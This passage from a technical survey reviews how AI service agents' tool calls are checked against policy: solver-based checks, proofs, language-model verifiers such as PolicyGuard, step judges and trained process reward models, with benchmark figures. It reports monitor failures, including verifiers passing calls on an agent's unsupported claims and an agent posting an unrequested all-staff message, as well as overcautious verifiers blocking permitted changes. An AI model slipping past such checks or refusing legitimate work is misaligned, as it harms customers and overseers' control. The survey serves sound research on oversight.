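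4. An SMT solver compares the meaning of the translations. By default, all three must support the claim that the premise implies the conclusion. Otherwise the service reports that the translation is ambiguous.
5. The solver combines the premise with the policy. If the conclusion must then be true, the answer is valid, and if it must be false, the answer is invalid. If it could be either, the service calls the answer satisfiable and gives an example of each case. If the premise itself contradicts the policy, the result is "impossible".

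An and colleagues illustrate this with a park that charges $37.50 in the low season. Seniors get 40% off but pay a $10 processing fee, and tax adds 10%. Visitors can pay up to half of the fee with credits. Each credit is worth $1 but costs $0.60, and credits are sold in blocks of five. Anyone who uses credits gets a discount of at most 25%. A senior with $35.40 asks whether she can visit, and a chatbot tells her she doesn't have enough.

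Without credits she would pay (37.50 × 0.6 + 10) × 1.1 = $35.75, which she cannot afford. With credits, the fee before tax rises to $38.125, but she can cover $15 of it with credits that cost $9. Her total is (23.125 + 9) × 1.1 = $35.34, which she can afford. The solver finds this combination and reports that the chatbot's answer does not follow from the policy. Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, two models from 2025, marked the answer correct because they assumed that the smaller discount would make credits a bad deal.

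### What "99% soundness" means

In logic, a sound method never proves anything false. An and colleagues use the word for a statistical measure:

soundness = 1 − (wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers checked)

In a test, the service checked 563 question-and-answer pairs about policy documents, three times each, without any human review of the rules. It accepted 10 wrong answers in 1,689 decisions, a soundness of 99.4%. Recall is the share of correct answers it accepted.

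| | Soundness | Recall | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three translations that must all agree | 99.4% | 14.9% | 10 of 558 |
| One translation | 98.4% | 28.0% | 27 of 558 |
| Three language models judging the text, all in agreement | 98.2% | 32.4% | 30 of 558 |

A service that accepted nothing would have a soundness of 100%. An and colleagues acknowledge that their measure rewards abstention, so they also report recall. They chose soundness because their customers want to know how often a request will end in a wrong approval. A person reading an approved answer instead needs to know how often approved answers are wrong. In this test, 10 of the 179 approved answers were wrong, or about 1 in 18.

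Requiring agreement prevented 17 wrong approvals but roughly halved recall, so the service failed to approve about 85% of the correct answers. A company would have to revise those answers or pass them to a person. Each check also takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, a noticeable delay in a live chat. With only one translation, the service did about as well as three language models that judged the text directly, so the solver alone did not clearly improve the results.

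A language model can recover some rejected answers by using the service's explanations to revise them. On policies from six businesses, which people had helped to refine, three rounds of revision raised the share that the service marked valid from 9% to 46%. Those figures are the service's own verdicts, so they don't establish how many of the revised answers were right. According to AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, the service returns findings but doesn't block anything, so the application has to act on them.

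### What a proof leaves open

A proof that a check matches its rule can be valid even when the rule is the wrong one. The check in Bhat and colleagues' Lean example accepts refunds to a gift card, which the retail policy allows for returns but not for cancellations. If an engineer attached the check to cancellations, it would let forbidden refunds through, and its proof would still be correct. A check could also have had a valid proof that it matched the reversed telecom rule that Yu and colleagues caught by replaying old conversations.

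Some policies have no single meaning to formalise. An and colleagues studied Ryanair's refund policy, under which a passenger "may be entitled" to a refund after a delay of five hours. The policy does not specify whether this includes passengers who took the delayed flight, and only the airline can settle that. It also denies refunds to passengers who missed a flight that operated, then lists exceptions further on. The automatic translation did not link the exceptions to the rule, so it produced two conflicting rules for people denied boarding. This mistake became visible when the service returned "impossible" for a correct answer.

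A review that took several person-hours raised soundness on this policy from 96.8% to 100% and recall from 25% to 45.5%. The test had only 62 items, and the reviewers had used some of them while making their corrections. After the review, the check approved none of the 18 wrong answers, but with so few, the true rate of wrong approvals could still be as high as about 15%.

Review also becomes harder as policies grow. A 274-page document produced 1,467 rules, and in the 2025 version of their paper, Bayless, Buliani and colleagues describe policies of this size as challenging for people to vet. In June 2026, AWS announced tools to reduce the manual work (*Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows*, 2026).

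The inputs can be false even when the rules are right, for instance when a customer lies. AWS warns that its checks validate exactly what they receive, so they don't protect against manipulated input. LeanGuard is safer in this respect because it takes facts from the company's database instead of the agent's text. Its guarantee still holds only if the code reads the database correctly and every consequential call goes through the guard.

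Consent is harder to establish than a database value. LeanGuard's design calls for the customer to approve the exact action on a confirmation screen, with each approval authorising that action only once. In the τ²-bench experiments, a language model instead read the conversation and recorded whether the customer had agreed. It sometimes got this wrong, and in one case it omitted a limit the customer had set on the payment. LeanGuard could therefore apply the consent rule correctly to a false record.

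A proof covers only the rules that somebody formalised. Sankar and colleagues audited the 88 conversations that the judge flagged despite the guard and its feedback. They found errors by the judge, but also requirements missing from the formal policy, including the limit on the total data an agent may add over several refills. Checking that limit would require only a running total. The formal policy also had no rule against transferring a customer to a human too early. That rule is much harder to write as code because it depends on what the agent and the customer have already tried.

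## Asking a language model to check each step

Before an airline agent in τ²-bench changes a booking, it must list the details of the change and get an explicit yes from the customer. A program can search for the yes, but it has trouble checking whether the agent listed all the details first. A customer may say "yes, book it" before hearing the price, or agree to a summary that leaves out a $50 bag. A keyword search finds a yes in both conversations, although neither customer has approved the booking the agent is about to make. Yu and colleagues left the listing requirement out of the code they used to count violations because they considered it impossible for a machine to check.

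A second language model can read the conversation, compare the summary with the call, and judge whether the customer agreed after hearing it. This takes only a prompt and a copy of the policy, so a company can try it without collecting step labels or writing code for each rule. But every check requires running the second model, and its judgment may be wrong.

### How PolicyGuard checks a call

Kang and colleagues released PolicyGuard, a verifier of this kind, in June 2026. Suppose a customer picks a flight and says "yes, book it", and the agent immediately calls book_reservation:

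1. A program holds the call. It lets lookups through without a check.
2. The program sends the verifier the proposed call, the full policy, a checklist for that tool, and the conversation so far, including the results of earlier tool calls.
3. The verifier marks each item on the checklist as met or not met. For a booking, the items include searching for flights, offering travel insurance, and getting the customer's confirmation after a full summary. The prompt tells the verifier to trust facts only if a tool result confirms them, and to mark a required action as unmet if it never took place.
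4. The verifier passes or blocks the call. After a block, the agent receives one to three sentences of advice in place of a booking. In this case, the advice might be to offer insurance, then list the flights, passengers, bags and total price and ask the customer to confirm.

GPT 5.4 wrote the checklists from the policy, and another model pass corrected them. Kang and colleagues compared the airline checklists with the policy by hand and found that 34 of the 43 requirements appeared exactly, eight appeared in part, and one was missing: the rule against changing the cabin after the customer has flown part of the trip. Two of the 48 checklist items had no basis in the policy, and the checklists listed three free bags for some passengers who are allowed four under the policy.

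Because of such errors, the prompt treats the policy as the authority and the checklist as a guide. In one experiment, the researchers removed the policy and told the verifier to block a call if any checklist item was unmet. The share of calls it blocked rose from 44% to 60%, and the agent's success rate on permitted changes fell from 44% to 29%.

### Results on the airline tasks

Kang and colleagues tested PolicyGuard on the 50 airline tasks, running each task four times with agents from three companies. The agent should make a permitted change in 26 tasks and refuse a forbidden one in the other 24. The verifier was always the same model as the agent. They also tested ToolGuard, whose generated code checks calls without reading the conversation. The table shows pass^4 scores.

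| Agent | No verifier | ToolGuard | Model with policy only | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 48% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 74% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 50% | 60% |

PolicyGuard raised the three agents' pass^4 by 12, 6 and 12 percentage points. ToolGuard raised pass^4 for GPT 5.4 but lowered it for the other two agents, mainly by blocking changes that the policy allows. Without a verifier, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 13 of the 26 permitted changes in all four trials, but with ToolGuard it completed only five. GPT 5.4's average success rate also fell, from 64% to 57.5%, but its pass^4 rose because its results became more consistent across trials.

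ToolGuard was limited in this test mainly because it couldn't see the dialogue. Even with a model as the verifier, no permitted change succeeded when Kang and colleagues hid the dialogue from it. PolicyGuard's advice also seems to help agents recover from a block. On permitted changes, conversations with GPT 5.4 grew by about four messages with PolicyGuard and six with ToolGuard, whose fixed error messages often led the agent to retry blindly.

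Because there were only 50 tasks, the size of the gains is uncertain. The 95% interval runs from 2 to 24 points for GPT 5.4 and from 0 to 26 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the researchers ran four more trials and found that average success rose by 4 points, with an interval from 0.5 to 7.5. Across the three agents, PolicyGuard turned 20 failures into successes and five successes into failures, a difference unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.003). But forbidden requests accounted for 13 of the net gain of 15 tasks. On permitted changes, PolicyGuard gained seven tasks and lost five, so there is little evidence that it helps agents complete legitimate work.

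### Where the verifier went wrong

Kang and colleagues read some of the conversations in which PolicyGuard made a mistake. In one, a customer answered a summary with "Yes, I confirm the changes and the payment. Please go ahead." The Gemini verifier blocked the call because the answer wasn't literally the word "yes". In another, it required a formal offer of insurance, including the cost and benefits, to a customer who had already declined it. Gemini passed both tasks in all four trials without a verifier, but with the verifier it passed the first in only one trial and the second in two.

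The false passes they found occurred when a verifier relied on the agent's claims without a tool result to support them. A Claude verifier approved a call based on the agent's claim that a $200 gift card would cover a $192 fare difference, and a Gemini verifier approved one based on the claim that a certain flight existed. The airline's tools rejected both calls, so no harm resulted.

Task scores miss a more common fault, in which the agent makes a call without first doing a required lookup. PolicyGuard prompts the verifier to mark a missing lookup as unmet, but 29% of the calls GPT 5.4 completed on permitted-change tasks were still made without one, compared with 34% without a verifier. The share fell much more for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 15% to 4%. Many of the remaining cases are probably false passes, which simple code could catch by searching the trace for the required lookup.

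Claude Sonnet 4.5 made similar mistakes when it reviewed 160 calls for Yu and colleagues. It disagreed with their hand-written code on 77 of them. In 30 of these, the transcript showed that the model had the facts wrong. Four times, for example, it ruled that a booking made 23 hours earlier had missed the 24-hour cancellation window. The code was wrong in three cases, and one remained unresolved. The other 43 depended on how to read the confirmation rule. In 19 of those, the question was whether the agent had properly listed the details before the user said yes. The sample deliberately included many violations, so these counts don't give an error rate for ordinary traffic.

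### Retail and telecom

In the other two domains, retail and telecom, PolicyGuard barely changed the results. With GPT 5.4 as both agent and verifier, the number of tasks the agent completed in all four trials rose by one in each domain, out of 114. With a verifier that had the policy but no checklist, the agent completed six fewer tasks in retail and five fewer in telecom than with no verifier. Without specific points to check, the verifier apparently blocked too many permitted calls.

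PolicyGuard runs only before state-changing calls, and in telecom a better model would not remove that limit. In their later work on PolicyGuide, Kang and colleagues prove that even a perfect verifier can guarantee compliance only if it runs before every action that could be the first to break the procedure. For a telecom agent, those actions include ordinary messages.

### A second opinion from the same model, or a cheaper one

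It would be cheaper to have the agent review its own call before making it. Kang and colleagues tested this on the airline tasks by returning each proposed change to GPT 5.4 with the same policy and checklist the verifier receives. They also tried the smaller GPT 5.4-mini as the verifier. The agent in every row is GPT 5.4, and the percentages are pass^4 scores.

| Who checks the call | All tasks | Forbidden requests | Permitted changes | Average time per task |
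|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 46% | 75% | 19% | 32 seconds |
| The agent itself | 50% | 83% | 19% | not reported |
| GPT 5.4-mini | 52% | 92% | 15% | 33 seconds |
| GPT 5.4 as a separate verifier | 58% | 100% | 19% | 45 seconds |

Self-checking achieved a third of the separate verifier's gain, possibly because an agent reviewing its own call is already working from one interpretation of the conversation, although the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. The smaller verifier achieved half of the gain and added almost no time. Self-checking and the smaller verifier differed by two points, which is one task out of 50, so their order could easily change in another sample.

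Weaker agents may benefit more. When GPT 5.4-mini was both agent and verifier, PolicyGuard raised pass^4 from 20% to 36%. Almost all of this gain again came from refusing forbidden requests.

Using the same model as agent and verifier makes comparisons between companies fairer, but the verifier may favour work that resembles its own. The evidence is mixed. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark of agents that work with images and tools, scored the same traces with several judges. A Qwen judge rated Qwen agents 6.8% higher than a Gemini judge did, but other agents only 1.3% higher. A Claude judge showed no such preference. A company can test for this bias by having a model from another family judge a sample of its traces.

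### What the checks cost

Yu and colleagues argue that a model should not judge every call while customers wait. They built their own version of PolicyGuard's method and compared it with NOMOS. Their version made 347 model calls over 250 airline conversations. Conversations took 37.1 seconds on average, 74% longer than the 21.3 seconds with NOMOS. NOMOS's code takes a few microseconds per decision and calls no model.

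Kang and colleagues report similar figures. Their verifiers ran about 1.3 to 1.6 times per conversation and added 13 to 45 seconds, compared with 1.4 times and 16 seconds in the reimplementation. This lengthened conversations by 40% to 66%. The 74% figure is higher partly because the conversations in Yu and colleagues' test were short to begin with.

Based on Kang and colleagues' totals, the verifier added low fees of between 0.7 and 1.6 cents per conversation. With GPT 5.4, a desk that handled 100,000 such conversations a month would pay about $1,100 more. The delay is likely to matter more than the fees, because it falls just before a booking or cancellation. A typical successful check by GPT 5.4 took about eight seconds, which a customer might not notice in a written chat but would find long on the telephone.

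The main disagreement is over how much the extra time and money improve results. In Yu and colleagues' test, average success was nearly equal, at 47.2% with the model verifier and 47.6% with NOMOS. The verifier scored higher on pass^5, 38% against 32%, but the 95% interval for the difference runs from 6 points in favour of NOMOS to 18 points in favour of the verifier.

When Yu and colleagues used a locally run model as the verifier, pass^5 fell to 16%, clearly below NOMOS. A company that can't send conversations to an outside provider may therefore benefit much less from this method.

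Each group's experiment supports a narrower conclusion than its general argument. Kang and colleagues showed that a verifier that reads the conversation beats code that doesn't. Their result doesn't show that a model beats code like NOMOS, which does take the customer's yes from the conversation. Yu and colleagues showed that such code can roughly match a model on task success at almost no running cost. But NOMOS checks only for the yes, not for the full summary that should come before it. Skipping the summary often leaves the final database unchanged, so comparing task success can't show how often each method misses that violation. To measure that, experts would have to label the confirmations in both sets of conversations.

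In *TACT-Bench*, Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues (2026) adapted PolicyGuard and ToolGuard to a retail service desk and six agent models, some of them newer. Each reduced failures with manipulative customers by only 8 to 9 points on average, while the hand-written code preserved more of the agents' legitimate work.

### How well models judge steps in general

PolicyGuard's scores reflect both the verifier's judgement and the agent's ability to recover after being blocked. AgentProcessBench, a dataset by Fan and colleagues, measures only the judgement. Its 1,000 traces come from five models working on 200 tasks in web research, question answering, tool use and τ²-bench customer service. The judge reads a whole trace and labels each of the agent's steps as correct, neutral or wrong. Fan and colleagues compared the labels of 20 models with human labels on all 8,509 steps. They also measured how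 often each model found the first wrong step, or recognised that there was none.

| Judge | Steps labelled correctly | First error located | Steps, τ²-bench only | First error, τ²-bench only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, with reasoning | 81.6% | 65.8% | 83.4% | 63.6% |
| Kimi K2.5, with reasoning | 75.9% | 62.4% | 78.3% | 65.6% |
| GPT-5.2-Chat | 74.8% | 61.1% | 80.4% | 58.4% |
| Qwen3-30B, with reasoning | 68.5% | 52.0% | 71.8% | 61.6% |
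| Llama 3.3 70B | 54.4% | 42.1% | 56.9% | 46.8% |

The step scores look better than they are because most steps are correct. Based on the published shares of correct steps, a judge that approved every step would score roughly 63% overall and 66% on τ²-bench. Llama 3.3 scored lower than that, and Qwen3-30B scored only slightly higher.

People don't agree perfectly either, and the annotators had help from model-written labels when they reached 89.1% agreement. A separate group labelled 100 of the traces without this help and matched the final labels on 84.1% of steps. Fan and colleagues conclude that the model labels introduced little bias, though the help may also have raised agreement among the original annotators. Judged against the 84.1% figure, the best judge was already close to human performance at labelling steps.

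Finding the first error is harder than labeling each step, and it matters more for a verifier that has to stop the agent in time. The gap in accuracy is partly because steps that depend on an earlier mistake also count as wrong. Suppose an agent accepts a customer's false claim at step 5 of a 12-step conversation and relies on it until the end. A judge that notices the problem only at step 6 labels 11 of the 12 steps correctly but misses the first error. If the agent issued a refund at step 5, the judge is too late to prevent it.

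The test also lets judges read what happened after each step. A verifier at a service desk has only the trace up to that step, so it could be less accurate on the same steps, particularly exploratory ones whose value becomes clear later.

Fan and colleagues looked more closely at the errors of Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3-30B and found that both called steps correct too often. Both did worst on neutral steps, which they often labelled correct. In a verifier, this bias produces false passes. PolicyGuard's false blocks suggest that the prompt can instead bias a model towards rejection. A model is more likely to approve a step when asked generally whether it is good, and more likely to object when given a checklist that treats missing evidence as a failure. A team that changes the prompt should therefore measure false passes and false blocks again.

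Even imperfect step labels can help choose among finished attempts. On the web research tasks, Fan and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2, in reasoning mode, pick one of eight attempts. Choosing by its verdict on the final result gave 56.6% accuracy, and also using its step labels raised this to 64.2%. Choosing a correct attempt whenever one existed would have given 77.4%. Labeling errors matter less here than when deciding whether to block a refund, because the judge only has to rank the attempts.

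### Mathematics, tool use and newer judges

Older models did better at finding errors in mathematics. *GPRM* (2026) lists scores on ProcessBench, where the judge must find the first wrong step in a mathematical solution. OpenAI's o1-mini, a 2024 model, found it in 75% to 89% of the flawed solutions, depending on the difficulty of the problems, and accepted at least 91% of those without errors. The scoring differs from AgentProcessBench's, but the contrast suggests that judging tool use is harder for models than checking a derivation, which contains all the information they need.

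Judges can also recognise that something went wrong without finding where. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) reports a test on failed runs by teams of agents, in which the older GPT-4o named the responsible agent in 60% of cases but the responsible step in only 7%. Some misses of this kind may come from differences in how steps are numbered. *AgentAtlas* (2026) found that judges did much better when an answer one step away also counted. Some judges may have picked the tool result that revealed an error, while the answer key listed the decision that caused it.

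The models tested in AgentProcessBench date from early 2026 or before, so its scores probably understate what current models can do. *Sandboxed Coding Agents are Competitive Omni-modal Task Solvers* (2026), a later study, used the same three labels on different traces. GPT-5.5 agreed most closely with the human labels, followed by GPT-5.4. The researchers considered smaller models such as GPT-5.4-mini inadequate for judging steps in detail. PolicyGuard's smaller verifier did better than this assessment might suggest, perhaps because it had a checklist and only one call to judge.

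Tools can help a judge as much as a newer model does. *AgentHorizon* (2026) tests whether judges can tell if an agent completed a long computer task. It measures balanced accuracy, the average of a judge's accuracy on successful runs and on failed runs. GPT-5.5 scored 68.6% when it only answered a prompt and 80.9% when it could inspect the trace with the tools of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Not all other models benefited. Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 76.0% with tools, approved a run in which the agent had posted an unrequested message to a channel for all staff. It also rejected a successful run because it objected to the folder where the agent had saved a copy of the code.

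## Training a model to score steps in a new domain

A prompted judge needs a capable model for every check, but a process reward model can be much smaller because it only learns to score steps from labelled examples. The training is routine. Most of the cost and mistakes come from the labels, which a new domain usually lacks.

### From labelled steps to a score

Training normally starts from an existing language model. The model reads a task and a partial trace, then outputs a probability q that the latest step is correct. If the label s is 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one, training lowers the average of

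loss = −s log q − (1 − s) log(1 − q)

Suppose an airline agent cancels a booking without looking up its date, so the step is labeled 0. A model that gives the step a 0.8 probability of being correct has a loss of 1.61, while one that gives it 0.1 has a loss of 0.11. In *MedPRMBench*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) used this kind of loss to train an 8-billion-parameter model to check medical reasoning, with one pass over 13,740 traces. The model rejects any step it scores below 0.5. Other teams train a model to choose the better of two actions, or to write out its reasoning before giving a verdict.

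A label can record whether a step is valid or how likely the task is to succeed from that point. These can differ, since a step that merely restates the problem is valid but makes no progress. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate model for each.

### Labels from rollouts

To train the model that predicts success, Fadeeva and colleagues sampled 10 continuations from each partial trace and used the fraction that reached the correct answer as the label. For a training set of 10,828 questions, with three traces per question and ten steps per trace, this method needs

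10,828 × 3 × 10 × 10 = 3,248,400 continuations

In mathematics, each continuation is a few hundred words of text from a small model, and comparing its answer with the key takes almost no computation. At a simulated service desk, a program has to restore the database to its state at the step being scored, run the agent and a simulated customer to the end of the conversation, and grade the result. In Kang and colleagues' tests, an airline conversation with GPT 5.4 took 32 seconds on average. If a continuation takes half as long, running 3.2 million in sequence would take about 600 days. A team could run a thousand at once and finish within 15 hours, but at an assumed two cents each it would pay about $65,000, and it would have to pay again after a major policy change. The simulated customer also makes mistakes, any of which can give a good step a bad label.

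Slow tools are also a problem in scientific work. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Sci-PRM* that some calls to scientific software, such as searches for similar protein sequences, take one to five minutes. They labelled about 86,000 steps in biology, chemistry, physics and earth science. Their program first marked a step as wrong if its code crashed or its search returned nothing, so it also penalised sensible searches that found nothing. For each remaining step, it then generated continuations and marked the step as correct only if enough of them reached the right answer.

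This kind of cut-off adds noise. With ten continuations and a threshold of one half, a step with a true success rate of 60% gets the wrong label about one time in six. More continuations would reduce this error, but they wouldn't correct the airline example, in which an agent's lucky, unchecked cancellation scores higher than a careful lookup.

### Labels from stronger models

A strong model can label a whole trace in one reading, which takes far less compute than generating hundreds of continuations. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) compared such labels with those from rule-checking code on 3,311 tool calls. The code could not label 275 of them. On the rest, Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with the code 94% of the time. Claude passed 180 of the 1,095 calls that the code marked as violations, but flagged only 11 of the 1,941 that the code marked as compliant.

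Nobody has checked which label was right in all these cases. Still, the pattern matches Fan and colleagues' finding that models label steps correct too often, and a scorer trained on such labels is likely to make the same error.

Having several models vote on each label removes some mistakes, but not the ones the models share. *ToolPRMBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) used three models, and the resulting labels matched human judgement in 96 of 100 sampled cases.

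### Planted errors and expert review

Another way to get labels is to introduce an error into a correct trace. A program could delete the lookup before a refund or replace the customer's credit card with someone else's gift card. The error's location is already known, so labeling it takes almost no extra work.

Zheng and colleagues did this for medicine. They defined 14 kinds of error and had language models rewrite correct reasoning to introduce them, for example by inventing a test result or leaving out a check for allergies. A program compared the two versions to confirm which steps had changed. Then 86 physicians from leading Chinese hospitals reviewed 14,982 candidate cases, nearly always with one physician annotating a case and a second checking it.

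Even experts disagree about which steps are wrong. When two physicians independently marked the wrong steps in a subset of 1,000 cases, they agreed on 84.7% of steps, somewhat less than Fan and colleagues' annotators did on tool use. Zheng and colleagues dropped 1,600 cases because a vote of three models did not support the physicians' corrections. This probably removed some human mistakes, but may also have removed cases where the physicians noticed something the models couldn't detect.

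The physicians' review improved the trained model even though a computer had planted the errors at known locations. Without the review, the model found 70.1% of the wrong steps instead of 76.7%, and it raised a false alarm on 5.6% of the sound traces instead of 2.1%.

What the model still misses depends heavily on the kind of error:

| Planted error | Wrong steps the trained model caught |
|---|---|
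| Altered number | 97.5% |
| Alternatives dismissed | 96.8% |
| Distracting detail added | 95.5% |
| Safety check left out | 68.8% |
| Medical fact replaced | 67.2% |
| Prerequisite step left out | 53.4% |

An altered number appears in the text, but detecting a missing prerequisite requires knowing what should have come first. The same is true when a customer service agent skips a required lookup. Adding traces with missing safety checks to the training data raised the share of those errors caught by 20 percentage points, compared with adding an equal number of similar traces without them. For missing prerequisites, the gain was only 7 points. False alarms on sound traces rose by about 1.5 points in both cases.

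The leading commercial and open general models had different weaknesses, doing worst on traces with redundant steps or distracting details. The best of them, GPT-5.4, scored 75.4% on the benchmark's main measure, which gives equal weight to recognising wrong and correct steps. The trained model scored 86.6%, but its training data contained errors produced in the same way as the benchmark's. Zheng and colleagues did not measure how well it finds wrong steps that arise naturally in medical reasoning, so its lead in a hospital could be much smaller.

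Training on planted errors also helps more on some benchmarks than on others. Li and colleagues inserted wrong actions into correct tool-use traces and trained a model on the altered traces. Accuracy rose by more than 22% in relative terms on one benchmark and barely changed on another.

### Labels from running the calls

Shang and colleagues built their training data in simulated applications that a program can reset. They produced each example as follows:

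1. A program fills in a policy template for one application. "Each operation must not exceed a limit" might become "Each transfer must not exceed $500", along with code that compares the amount with the limit.
2. A language model writes a customer request that should lead an agent to obey or break the rule.
3. An agent that has not read the policy proposes a tool call, and the program runs it on a fresh copy of the database.
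4. The program discards calls that fail or don't match the request. Claude Sonnet 5 and the rule-checking code each label the rest.

Running the call shows that it has a real effect, but not whether it complies with the policy, because a $600 transfer goes through whether or not the policy allows it. The label still depends on a model or on code. The method also needs an application that can be reset and rules that code can check from a single call. The ten families of rules include spending limits, time windows and access to other people's records, but nothing like a customer's consent.

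The researchers used these examples to train a guard, a model that reads the policy, the request and the proposed call, then decides whether to block the call. Over ten rounds, they trained Qwen3-14B on only about 1,500 examples, some of them repeats. Each round included calls the current guard had got wrong. None of the test applications appeared in training, but the familiar ones in the table resemble applications that did.

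| Guard | Violations missed, familiar applications | Legitimate requests blocked, familiar applications | Violations missed, unfamiliar applications | Legitimate requests blocked, unfamiliar applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, untrained | 19.6% | 3.6% | 17.1% | 2.0% |
| Trained on Claude's labels | 8.2% | 7.5% | 7.9% | 5.9% |
| Trained on the code's labels | 11.4% | 6.5% | 11.2% | 2.6% |
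| Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted only | 10.5% | 5.2% | 14.5% | 6.6% |

Training on Claude's labels more than halved the missed violations, and training on the code's labels cut them by 35% to 42%, but both trained guards blocked more legitimate requests than the untrained one. Much of this change came from the trained guards blocking more readily. The untrained guard often marked a call as needing verification, which did not stop the call. When Shang and colleagues counted every such answer as a block, the untrained guard missed 3.2% of violations on familiar applications and blocked 14.6% of legitimate requests, while the guard trained on Claude's labels missed 3.0% and blocked 12.5%. Training did make the guard better at separating violations from legitimate requests, but by less than the table suggests, so a team should try a different blocking threshold before paying for labels.

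The comparison between Claude's labels and the code's labels is also uncertain, because each training run generated its own examples. Shang and colleagues did not compare their guards with the rule-checking code, which could decide every case in the test. A learned guard is useful mainly for rules that nobody has turned into code. In a pilot with a different simulator and no further training, missed violations fell from 20% to 2.2%, but the share of legitimate calls that were blocked rose by about 13 percentage points.

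### Specialised against general scorers

ToolPRMBench tests whether a scorer can tell a correct tool call from a plausible wrong one. Li and colleagues built its 984 pairs of calls from four existing benchmarks, using two methods. In the first, an agent receives a correct trace up to some step and proposes the next call. If the tool or main arguments differ from the reference, the two calls form a pair. This isolates single mistakes. In the second, the agent attempts a whole task. If it fails, a language model finds the first wrong step and writes a corrected one. These errors are more realistic but harder to label. In one pair, the user wants files copied into a backup folder. The copy tool works only within the current folder, so the correct call changes folders first, while the wrong one tries to copy the files immediately using full file paths.

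The specialised scorers all started from Qwen3-4B and trained on 70% of the pairs from two of the benchmarks, BFCL and ToolSandbox. Results on GTA and ToolTalk therefore show how well the scorers handle unfamiliar tools. Guessing would score about 50%.

| Scorer | GTA and ToolTalk, average | BFCL | ToolSandbox | Average of all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 92.3% | 45.9% | 70.0% | 75.1% |
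| GPT-5 | 84.9% | 44.1% | 83.7% | 74.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 64.9% | 30.1% | 37.8% | 49.4% |
| Best scorer trained on mathematics | 52.8% | 45.0% | 60.8% | 52.8% |
| Specialised, trained to copy labels | 51.6% | 47.7% | 77.7% | 57.1% |
| Specialised, trained by reinforcement learning | 79.0% | 86.4% | 70.0% | 78.6% |

The best specialised scorer has the highest overall average, but its lead comes entirely from BFCL. GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were clearly better on the two benchmarks it had not trained on. Oddly, the general models did worse than guessing on BFCL, even though GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5 had helped to vet its labels. BFCL may contain a pattern that misleads an untrained judge but can be learned from a few hundred examples. If so, the specialised scorer has learned more about BFCL than about tools in general.

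Training the scorer to copy labels made it worse than its own starting point on unfamiliar tools, while reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for reasoning its way to the right choice, made it better. A 4-billion-parameter scorer costs much less to run than GPT-5, which matters when an agent needs several candidates scored at every step.

Zhao and colleagues likewise report that general judges do worse on steps that call tools. They measure F1, which combines the share of a judge's positive verdicts that are right with the share of actual positives it finds. GPT-5-Mini's F1 was 0.83 on steps without a tool call and 0.53 on steps with one. Their own 8-billion-parameter scorer, Sci-PRM, got 0.83 and 0.56.

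Most of this drop probably has little to do with tools. The F1 score of random guessing also fell, from 0.61 to 0.35, because F1 depends on how many steps are correct. If the guesses were fair coin flips, those scores imply that about 78% of the steps without tools were correct, but only about 27% of the steps with them. GPT-5-Mini beat guessing by 0.22 on steps without tools and by 0.18 on steps with them, so tools made steps only slightly harder to score.

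The stronger argument for Sci-PRM is speed. On tool steps about molecules and proteins, the untrained base model judged 51% correctly. When it could run the code, it judged 86% correctly but needed almost five minutes per step, mostly waiting for outside services. Sci-PRM judged 76% correctly in under a second each.

A scorer trained in one field can sometimes judge steps in another. The medical scorer was trained without step labels from mathematics, yet it beat six of nine mathematical scorers on ProcessBench, the test of finding the first error in a solution. In the other direction, the best mathematical scorer found only 32% of the wrong medical steps. A team without its own labels may therefore do better with a scorer from a field that depends on context and facts than with one trained on mathematics.

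### Is it worth scoring steps at all?

*Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (2025) challenges the assumption that step scores are better than a single score for the whole answer. It compares how well four kinds of verifier choose among candidate answers in 14 subject areas, including law and biology. Two judge only the outcome and two judge each step. In each pair, one outputs a number directly and the other writes a critique first.

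Outcome scoring did about as well as step scoring among verifiers that output a number. Among verifiers that write a critique, step scoring was not competitive, while outcome scoring gave the most reliable gains of the four combinations and helped in every subject.

The study's first explanation is label noise, since its step labels came from a language model. The second is trace length. If a scorer wrongly rejects 2% of good steps and a single rejection fails the whole trace, it will reject 18% of correct ten-step traces and 64% of correct fifty-step traces. An outcome verifier makes one judgement however long the trace is. Step scorers also have trouble when a model makes a mistake, notices it and recovers, because the trace contains a wrong step but should pass.

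Other results show that step scores can still add information. Fadeeva and colleagues tested a small model on mathematics, science, common sense and logic puzzles, using a step scorer trained on mathematics. A plain majority vote among 25 answers was right 56.2% of the time on average. Weighting the votes by step scores raised this to 59.4%. Their own method, which uses both step scores and predictions of success to accept or reject each step as the model writes it, reached 63.1%. Accuracy rose from 63.4% to 70.3% on science questions and from 46.6% to 54.5% on common-sense questions. The method used about 6.5 times as much computation as the plain vote, so a plain vote with more samples might achieve part of the gain.

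They also removed each signal in turn. When they used only the predictions of success, accuracy fell from 63.1% to 62.4%, and at a setting that trusted the scores less, from 61.9% to 57.5%. So the step scores add information that the predictions of success lack. But a search that always kept the candidates with the highest step scores got only 44.8% of the science questions right, compared with 56.0% for a single unchecked answer. A search that selects strongly for high scores ends up choosing steps that the scorer has mistakenly rated highly.

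Zheng and colleagues found much the same in medicine. Step scores improved a majority vote in all six of their comparisons, by 0.24 to 1.10 points, though only the largest gain was statistically reliable. When the scorer alone chose the answer, it did worse than the vote in five of the six. Zhao and colleagues had more success using Sci-PRM alone to choose answers. It beat a majority vote by 1.5 to 2.1 points on three scientific benchmarks.

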